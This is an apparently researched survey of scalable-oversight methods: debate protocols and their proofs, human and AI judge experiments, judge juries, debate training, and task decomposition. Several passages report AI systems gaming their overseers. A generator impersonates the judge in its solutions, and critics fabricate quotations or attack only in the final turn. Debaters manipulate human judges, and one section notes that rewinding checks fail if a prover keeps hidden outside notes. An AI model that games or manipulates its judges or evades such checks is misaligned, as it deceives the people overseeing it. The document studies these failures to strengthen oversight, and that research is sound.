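The bet is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the verdict is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. The estimator gets the opposite reward. In earlier rounds, the protocol uses the estimates for the next set of subclaims in place of the verdict, so the estimator also loses reward for contradicting itself.

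Suppose that a dishonest prover offers 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the main claim to hold. Both systems know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. The estimator can say that each subclaim has a 99% chance of being true and that the main claim is false. These statements are consistent. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and bets "too low", it gains 0.01 in 99% of cases and loses 0.99 in the other 1%, for an average of

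0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Betting "too high" also gives an average of zero. The prover cannot profit from hiding an error so well that even the prover cannot find it.

An honest prover can have a problem here too. If all 100 subclaims are true and the estimator gives the same numbers, the prover can bet "too low" on any of them and win every time, but it gains only 0.01, so the correct argument earns hardly more than the false one.

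Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover to find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. If the conclusion depends on 100 subclaims all being true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be false.

By contrast, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of only 4, because overturning it would require a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, to be wrong. An estimator that denies this claim outright has to underrate at least one supporting study by at least 25 percentage points. The honest prover can pick that study and gain at least 0.25 instead of 0.01.

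The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so some true claims cannot win. Many mathematical proofs are unstable, for example, because they fail if a single step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe rejecting unstable arguments as erring on the side of safety, since the estimator can still defeat false arguments. They suggest sending such proofs to a proof checker and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

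The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol may still reward a wrong answer to a particular question. The estimator's work can also grow exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but constructing it the way the proof does requires knowing the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the current authors found the error, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

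Those three and Brown-Cohen later designed a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the second system no longer estimates anything. It can win by showing that the first system's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose the first system claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers it lists as supporting must then be false examples, so checking one at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing a false example. If it had instead claimed that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single false example would reverse the majority, and the second system might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let the second system win by objecting that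 an argument is this fragile.

If the subclaims have subclaims of their own, the chances multiply. With three levels and a 25% chance at each, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 190 debates would expose it with 95% probability. Each debate takes one human judgement, whereas checking every subclaim at the lowest level would take 970,299 judgements if each claim had 99 subclaims.

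Unlike the prover-estimator guarantee, this one covers each individual question, and honesty is each system's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, so substantial improvement would require assumptions about how people reach their answers.

### How much the judge has to read

Human time is often the most expensive part of oversight. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures it with *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits a judge can read, from the question and the debate combined, and still be sure of reaching the right verdict.

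The number can be very small because the debaters tell the judge where to look. It takes about 10 bits to identify one page out of 1,000 and about 20 to identify one out of a million. In the paper's method, the first system writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, each of which combines two bits into one. The second system gives the address of a step that it says is wrong. The judge reads the address, the two inputs and the result, so for a computation of s steps, the judge reads at most

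log₂(s) + 3 bits

For a million steps this is about 23 bits, although the record of the debate is at least a million bits long.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the size of the question in bits, are essentially the PSPACE problems. The match is not exact because the judge may also need some fixed advice for each question size. If the answer can depend on every bit of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits, so the number of bits can't be reduced much further.

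The paper concludes that a question of one million bits needs only around 20 queries, "regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. This is too optimistic for harder problems. The same formula gives about 43 bits if checking the debate takes n² steps, and about 63 if it takes n³. Those numbers are still small, but a human judgement is a much larger unit than a bit and may involve reading a page or consulting an expert. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the obfuscated arguments problem. If the honest system could not find the right address, the judge learns nothing useful from reading 23 bits.

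### Proofs without an honest opponent

Every form of debate needs a second system that is willing and able to oppose a false claim. If the same flawed training process produced both systems, both may miss an error or have a reason to hide it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call the assumption that one system is truthful "particularly concerning" and show how an evaluator can sometimes do without it by questioning a single untrusted prover.

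Their main idea is to check a random sample. Suppose that an AI system sorts 20,000 customer complaints and reports that most of them, 11,000, are about late delivery. For "most" to be false, at least 1,000 of its 20,000 labels would have to be wrong, or 5%. If at least 5% are wrong, the chance that 60 random checks find no wrong label is at most

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

So 60 checks would expose a false conclusion at least 95.4% of the time. The same 60 checks would be enough for 20 million complaints, as long as a false conclusion still required 5% of the labels to be wrong.

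The prover could also cheat by choosing its labels after seeing which ones the evaluator wants to check, so it has to commit to all of them first. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, it does this by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list of labels. With any realistic amount of computing power, it could not change a label later without being detected. The prover must also prove that its conclusion follows from the labels. For complaints, the evaluator can check this by counting. In a longer analysis, the evaluator could not repeat the calculation, so the prover supplies a short cryptographic proof instead.

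A computation is *ε-robust* if changing a fraction ε of the answers it relies on cannot change its result. The evaluator then needs a number of checks proportional to 1/ε. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the answers come from fallible people, and that designers can often add it by rewording a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Asking more people helps less if they all make the same mistake. In that case, the sampled answers will match the evaluator's judgement and the wrong conclusion will pass.

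The protocol also rejects a conclusion if any check fails. An honest system whose labels match the evaluator's judgement 99% of the time would have about a 45% chance of failing at least one of 60 checks. If the evaluator checked more labels, the protocol could allow a few mismatches, but the system would still have to predict the evaluator's judgements closely.

Sampling does not work for fragile claims such as "these 1,000 pages contain no breach". If only one page contains a breach, a random sample of 60 pages will miss it 94% of the time. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can efficiently check every computation that relies on a black box such as human judgement. Roughly speaking, if the result depends on every answer being right, the evaluator has to check every answer.

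The same claim is too sensitive for Li and colleagues' protocol and too unstable for prover-estimator debate. The original debate and the doubly-efficient version can handle it if people would agree on what counts as a breach and an honest second system reads all the pages. An evaluator checking a fragile claim therefore still needs a second system they can trust to look for the flaw.

### Rewinding the prover

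An evaluator who runs the AI system on their own computers can make it commit to its answers without cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) introduced *rewindable interactive proofs*, which rely on a computer's ability to save a model's exact state and restore it later.

The evaluator lets the prover work out all its answers, then saves the prover's state. It asks for answer 17, restores the saved state, asks for answer 4,052, and so on. Because the prover starts from the same state each time, it cannot adapt one answer to fit another, just as if it had written them all down beforehand. The prover also has to show that its conclusion follows from its answers, and the evaluator checks this by reading a few places in a specially encoded record of the computation. The guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

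Guan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their classifier, modelled on the judge in Irving and colleagues' first debate experiment, sees only six pixels of an image and names the right digit 59.4% of the time. The prover had to show that the classifier named a particular digit for a majority of random six-pixel views. The number of views ranged from 256 (2⁸) to about 67 million (2²⁶).

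The evaluator consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, and the median hardly changed as the number of views grew (it was 80 for 67 million views). The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. So few checks were enough because the majorities were large. In a typical case, reversing the result would have required changing about 31% of the classifier's answers, and the chance that 76 random checks all miss that many errors is tiny. If changing 5% had been enough, the same certainty would have taken about 550 checks.

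Guan and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept. They selected 50 images for which the majority was correct and fairly robust, so the test does not show how often real tasks are robust enough. A simple majority vote does not need a prover, since the evaluator could estimate the result by looking at about as many random views. The method would be more useful for tasks in which later questions depend on earlier answers, but the test included no such tasks. The method reduced work only for the evaluator. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct calculation would have.

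The guarantee fails if the prover has any memory that the evaluator does not rewind. A system that could write to an outside file might record each question, read the list after every restoration, and adjust its answers to fit. AI agents often keep notes, use online tools and exchange messages with other agents. An evaluator would have to cut off all of these or restore them along with the model. Saving and restoring a large model also takes time, which the paper does not count.

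## What debate has done in experiments

Experiments test whether real judges, rather than the ideal judges assumed in the theorems, reach better verdicts with a debate than without one. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer. In many experiments, the consultant is equally likely to be assigned the right answer or the wrong one.

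Before 2025, debate helped mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In a typical set-up, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show the judge verified quotations from it. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one and two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AI models helped judges who could not see the text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found mixed results when judges could see everything the debaters saw. Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported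 a gain.

These early gains may not carry over to judging superhuman work. A judge who has not read a story may benefit just from hearing quotations, but an evaluator of superhuman work can often see all of it and still not understand it. Most newer experiments give the debaters no text that the judge cannot see.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. One pair was about whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s limited an existing market or focused on exploratory research. About half the participants in each group started with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater spoke three times, for at most 100 words.

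Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant change. In the consultancy group, where people could question a single AI system that argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The study split its 507 participants across five experiments, and these percentages match groups of only 92 and 80 people. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. It finished nine points above the consultancy group, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this small. The evidence that debate corrected people's beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works better than consultancy.

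Combining several people's verdicts gave the best results. Carro and colleagues sorted individual answers into groups and counted each group's votes. After a debate, simple majorities were right 62.5% of the time. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised this to 65.3%. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. Discussion did not help, as accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked the debate over for three to ten minutes.

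Rahman and colleagues (2025) had also sorted judges by their prior beliefs. According to Carro and colleagues, people in that experiment gained less from debate but started from a higher level. Each participant judged more than one debate, so an earlier debate could have influenced a later verdict.

Debaters may also win over human judges by how they argue. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and the judges had not read the story. In most debates, the researchers had one side exploit a known weakness in human judgement by speaking at greater length, using jargon, relying on logical fallacies, or trying to anchor the judge to information from early in the debate. They assigned these tactics equally often to the right and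 the wrong side.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually significant. Liu and colleagues had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average attempt at manipulation might shift verdicts less. A model trained for a long time against human verdicts might find techniques that shift them more. Only 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate could tell which side was manipulating them. Those who could tell chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

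People picked the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order may have had a large effect, but there were only four stories and each always had the same order, so the difference could partly come from two of the stories being easier.

### When debate helps AI judges

Training with debate would rely mostly on AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models that were weaker than the debaters. The table shows how often each judge chose the true statement.

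| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were significant. Most of the models probably knew many of the answers from their training, which left little room for improvement. When Carro and colleagues instructed the models to start from a true or a false belief, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the other three large models. The researchers tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, because a judge of similar ability learns little from them and a much weaker one cannot assess their arguments.

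*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges in five combinations, on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles about patterns in grids. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and the judge labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. No model had to defend an answer it considered wrong, so this baseline was harder to beat than one that assigns the consultant a side at random.

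Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label, "correct" and "incorrect", and averages the two results. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly. Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as they did without debate.

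Debate helped only when the critic could classify solutions better than the judge could alone. In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, as Leike would expect. Debate still did not help in two of the pairs, because the judge could check solutions about as well as the critic. Adding a second consultant did not help in the two programming pairs where the researchers tried it, since it added more advocacy but no independent check.

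The judge also had to verify what the critic told it. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised what the critic had said. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the experiment cannot show which condition matters more. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and described the condition more simply, as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

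### Juries of AI models

A jury of several judges can be harder for a model to fool than a single judge, but it works well only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven model families labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority label of 100 people served as the right answer. The jury's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the nine had made their mistakes independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

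To estimate how many independent votes the jury is worth, Kohli applies the correction that evaluators use for reworded prompts, with judges in place of prompts. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the result is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so even a unanimous verdict is not near-certain to be right.

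People disagreed about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the shared mistakes may have been reasonable readings. But juries also added little on questions with clear answers. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models the right answer to each question and asked whether a solution matched it. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no jury reliably better than its best member on any of seven sets of graded work. On 82 of 83 items that one judge got confidently wrong, a jury of three other models gave the same wrong answer.

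A developer needs ground truth to find out which judge is best. Juries usually beat the average judge, so a jury can be a reasonable choice for a developer who lacks ground truth.

AI judges, like the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment, gained little from talking to each other. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, the best panel in each set-up was 0.7 to 3.3 points less accurate after a discussion than its strongest member alone. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate until they agreed, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority, so the discussion mostly spread the majority's view. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, but those judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may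 not explain the improvement.

### Training with debate

In most of these experiments, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. Training is a harder test, because the debaters can discover which mistakes the judge makes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran such a test at Google DeepMind. Each round of their debate had four steps:

1. A generator solves a competition mathematics problem and writes out its solution.
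2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The judge is frozen, meaning that it does not change during training.
4. The generator's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and learned from both. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

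The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, with the same generator and judge but no critic. Kenton and colleagues also trained a model with rewards from an answer key, to approximate the best result a judge's rewards could achieve. In the other runs, they used the answer key only to measure results.

To track the quality of the judge, they used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

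TP is the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are correct, and that the judge accepts 70 of these and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its MCC is

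(70 × 15 − 10 × 5) / √(80 × 75 × 25 × 20) ≈ 0.58

Now suppose the generator becomes more persuasive, and the judge accepts 74 of the correct answers and 22 of the wrong ones. The share of right verdicts falls only from 85% to 77%, because most answers are correct and the judge accepts nearly all the correct ones. The MCC falls to 0.24, which better reflects how the judge has almost stopped catching errors. Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking.

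At their best points in training, the models solved 72.6% of new problems without debate, 74.7% with it and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between the judge's rewards and perfect ones. Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With debate, both held steady for much longer. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use.

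The baseline generator learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions did this. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator in the debates did not develop these habits, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

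Slower training might explain some of this stability. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, by three quarters, and used only about half of each batch to train the generator to produce solutions. A baseline that learned this slowly might also have started hacking later. Debate's higher peak suggests that it did more than delay hacking, but this evidence comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs.

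The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it rarely conceded that one was correct. Some of its objections identified steps that the generator had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In preliminary experiments, a critic that did not train alongside the generator gave no improvement over the baseline.

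Kenton and colleagues also told the generator to give wrong answers, but it learned from the rewards to ignore this instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a relatively mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a learned goal.

#### A weaker judge and a second chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The baseline generator hacked this judge faster. A critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, training with the weakened judge made the generator almost as accurate as one trained with the full judge and a single critique. The reply gave no advantage with the full judge.

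The arguments were often poor. The critic made up quotations from the solution and wrote in capital letters, and the generator's replies became just as aggressive. Kenton and colleagues do not fully understand why the extra turn worked. The reply may have drawn the judge's attention back to the mathematics, which the judge discussed in more detail when there was a reply.

#### Length limits for the critic

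When the critic had no length limit, its critiques grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of training with debate unless developers restrict the debaters in some way. But a critic may be unable to explain a subtle error in 150 words.

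A critic can have the correct answer and still struggle to convey it to a judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train critics. One learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. Another was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too resistant to persuasion or too inconsistent to provide a useful training signal.

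All these results come from competition mathematics, where each problem has one right final answer and the judge assessed only that answer. A research plan or an essay has no such answer, and a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. The judge and the debaters were also similar models, so a person judging a superhuman system might make quite different mistakes.

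### When debaters learn to exploit the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with that of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic learned to agree at first and attack in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

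According to Kenton and colleagues, the difficulty of the problems may explain the difference. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of their problems and judge the solutions well. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words, which left it some room to improve. If most solutions are correct, a critic rewarded only for rejections can rarely earn a reward honestly.

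The two results may also be more similar than they seem. Without a length limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic also dominated its debates, and with a weakened judge the critic invented errors. Neither experiment separates the effect of the problems from those of the judge and the length limits. In both, the solver improved even when the critic misled the judge. A judge that rejects too many correct solutions still gives the solver an incentive to be correct, as long as it rejects wrong solutions more often.

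Developers also want to know how quickly a model will learn to fool a given judge. This might depend on the judge's own ability or on how far the judge is ahead of the model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate these explanations by training two small models on school mathematics, without debate. It paired the models with eight AI judges in 12 combinations.

The judges accepted more and more answers, but the models did not become detectably better at new problems. In one combination, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Even the best judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead of for the judge's acceptance, its accuracy rose by about five points, so the problem for that model was the judge, not the training method.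 The smaller model showed no clear gain from either kind of reward.

Better judges were harder to fool. Wang measured the share of wrong answers that a judge would have rejected at the start but accepted late in training. For the smaller model, this share was 98% with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and 37% with a judge of 7 billion from the same family. But size did not reliably predict the share across families, since three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at 37%, 67% and 85%.

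The evidence on how quickly judges give way is less clear. In a comparison Wang chose in advance, the judge with the greater lead over its model gave way 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what one would expect if the lead determined the speed. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of its lead. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved problems about as well as that model. The results therefore provide little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the system they judge, which is the situation researchers designed debate for.

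### Choosing the judge, rounds, length limits and panel

Before running debates, an evaluator can test whether they are likely to help. The test is to ask the critic and the judge separately which solutions are correct on a sample of tasks with known answers. If the critic does no better than the judge, Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that debate will add little. If the critic does better, the evaluator should also read some of the judge's explanations to see whether it checks the critic's claims. The sample should resemble the real task, since judges of the same size can differ greatly. During training, the evaluator should repeat the test at intervals and monitor the MCC, because a judge that works well at first can get worse as the model learns.

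A single critique is a sensible default when the evaluator only needs a verdict. In the three pairs where debate helped Elasky and colleagues' judges, the verdict after the full debate matched the verdict after the critic's opening message 94% to 99% of the time. In training, letting the generator reply is worth trying if the judge is weak. Speaking order may also matter, so the evaluator can have both sides write at the same time and swap the order in which the judge reads them, as Carro and colleagues did.

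The critic needs a length limit in training, and the evaluator has to find a suitable one through trial runs. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and found similar accuracy with each, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. If the critic wins against most correct solutions, either the limit is too loose or the judge is too weak.

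For human judges, the best-supported panel is one whose members vote separately, with each vote weighted by confidence, but only one experiment supports it. With AI judges, an evaluator who has a labelled sample should usually pick the most accurate judge and use it alone. The evaluator can use the same sample to estimate how much a jury would add. If the judges' errors correlate as strongly as in Kohli's experiment, three judges count as about 1.7 independent votes, and nine count as only 2.2.

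## Supervising strong models with weak labels and smaller tasks

Debate depends on a second system that can find the flaw. Without one, an evaluator can divide the work into parts small enough to judge. The evaluator can also label the work as well as possible and try to train the stronger model on those labels without it learning their mistakes.

### Dividing the work

A person normally has to read a long novel to judge a summary of it. It is much quicker to judge a summary of one chapter, or to check whether a summary of the book matches the chapter summaries.

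Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method based on this idea, *iterated amplification*. For a novel, it would work like this:

1. A person receives the question "What happens in this book?" and splits it into smaller questions, such as what happens in each chapter.
2. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions.
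3. The person combines the answers into a summary of the book.
4. The model trains to produce that summary directly.
5. The person repeats the process with the improved model, whose copies can now answer harder questions.

At first the model's answers are useless, so it learns from what the person can do alone. Later, the person and several copies of the model do slightly better together than one copy does alone, so the model can learn from their joint answers. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

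Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a problem and combine the answers, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment does not show whether people can split up real tasks. Christiano and colleagues thought people could, partly because the model can still improve when the split is inefficient, such as when ten copies working together do only 10% better than one.

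*Recursive reward modelling* uses the smaller tasks to help a person evaluate the work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give the example of training a model to write fantasy novels:

1. People train assistant models on jobs that people can judge unaided, such as summarising a plot or checking grammar.
2. The novel-writing model produces a book, and the assistants report on its plot, characters and prose.
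3. A person uses the reports to rate the book.
4. A reward model learns to predict such ratings, and the novel-writing model trains to score well.
5. The new model helps people evaluate a harder task, and the process repeats.

This works only if evaluating is easier than producing at every stage and the reports cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the plot is original, training may produce polished copies of existing books. The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment had a similar gap, and training made the answers less accurate and less concise. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose a list of things to check while another looks for omissions.

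### A test on whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a simple version of these ideas at OpenAI in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A program cut each book into passages. A model based on GPT-3 summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained the model on both. The same feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

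For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries on a scale of 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than those written by people.

Ratings for whole-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings for any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from one level to the next. During training, people judged each summary only against the text it was based on. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of summaries, so a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake would look correct.

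Suppose that an evaluator splits a task into 20 parts and judges each part correctly 98% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 judgements are correct is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About one evaluation in three therefore contains a mistake. With 100 parts, the chance that every judgement is correct falls to 13%. To judge all 20 parts correctly 95% of the time, the evaluator would need to be right about each part 99.7% of the time.

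The harm from a wrong judgement depends on how the parts combine, as with the arguments in a debate. One wrong judgement can reverse the verdict that all 20 parts of a program are safe, but it hardly changes an average of 20 chapter ratings. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would grow from one stage to the next, and suggested training models to find and correct earlier mistakes. Wu and colleagues tried training on all the levels, but this did not solve the problem. A model trained only on the first section of each book and on one step of combining summaries did about as well.

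A judge who assesses each part perfectly can still miss a fault that appears only in the whole. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, which the rest of the chapter shows is an invitation to dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also mention clues in mystery novels that seem trivial until the end, and resentment that builds through details too small to appear in any chapter summary.

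Software has similar faults. One part of an invoicing program might return prices with tax included while another part adds tax to the prices it receives. Each part could match its own description, yet customers would pay the tax twice. A test of the assembled program would catch this, but no such test exists for a missing theme in a summary. An evaluator who divides the work should therefore also examine the whole, at least on a sample.

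### Ruling out wrong answers

Evaluators can also divide a judgement among specialists. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has, but may be able to confidently rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy with such answers. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026.

Suppose a question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is the one in their field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" gives a *complementary label*, which rules out one option.

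Let A be the model's accuracy, and let q be the share of "no" labels for which the model avoided the ruled-out option. A correct answer always avoids it. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. This means that

1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and therefore

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

For example, if there are four options and the model avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. This estimate doesn't require a specialist to know any of the right answers.

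A "no" carries less information than a correct answer, so the evaluator needs more of them. To match the precision of n correct answers takes

n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

The number of "no" labels is about 3.9 times as large with four options and an accuracy of 70%, and 71 times as large with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-5-nano on sets of questions with known answers. The last two columns show the typical error (one standard deviation) of an estimate based on 300 labels, or 120 for GPQA.

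| Questions | Options | Accuracy on the full set | Error with correct answers | Error with "no" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 2.4 points | 8.0 points |
| MedQA (medicine) | 4 | 92.7% | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4 | 59.5% | 4.4 points | 9.4 points |

An evaluator who has a few correct answers can combine them with "no" labels. On MMLU-Pro, adding nine "no" labels for every correct answer reduced the typical error from 2.4 to 1.8 points.

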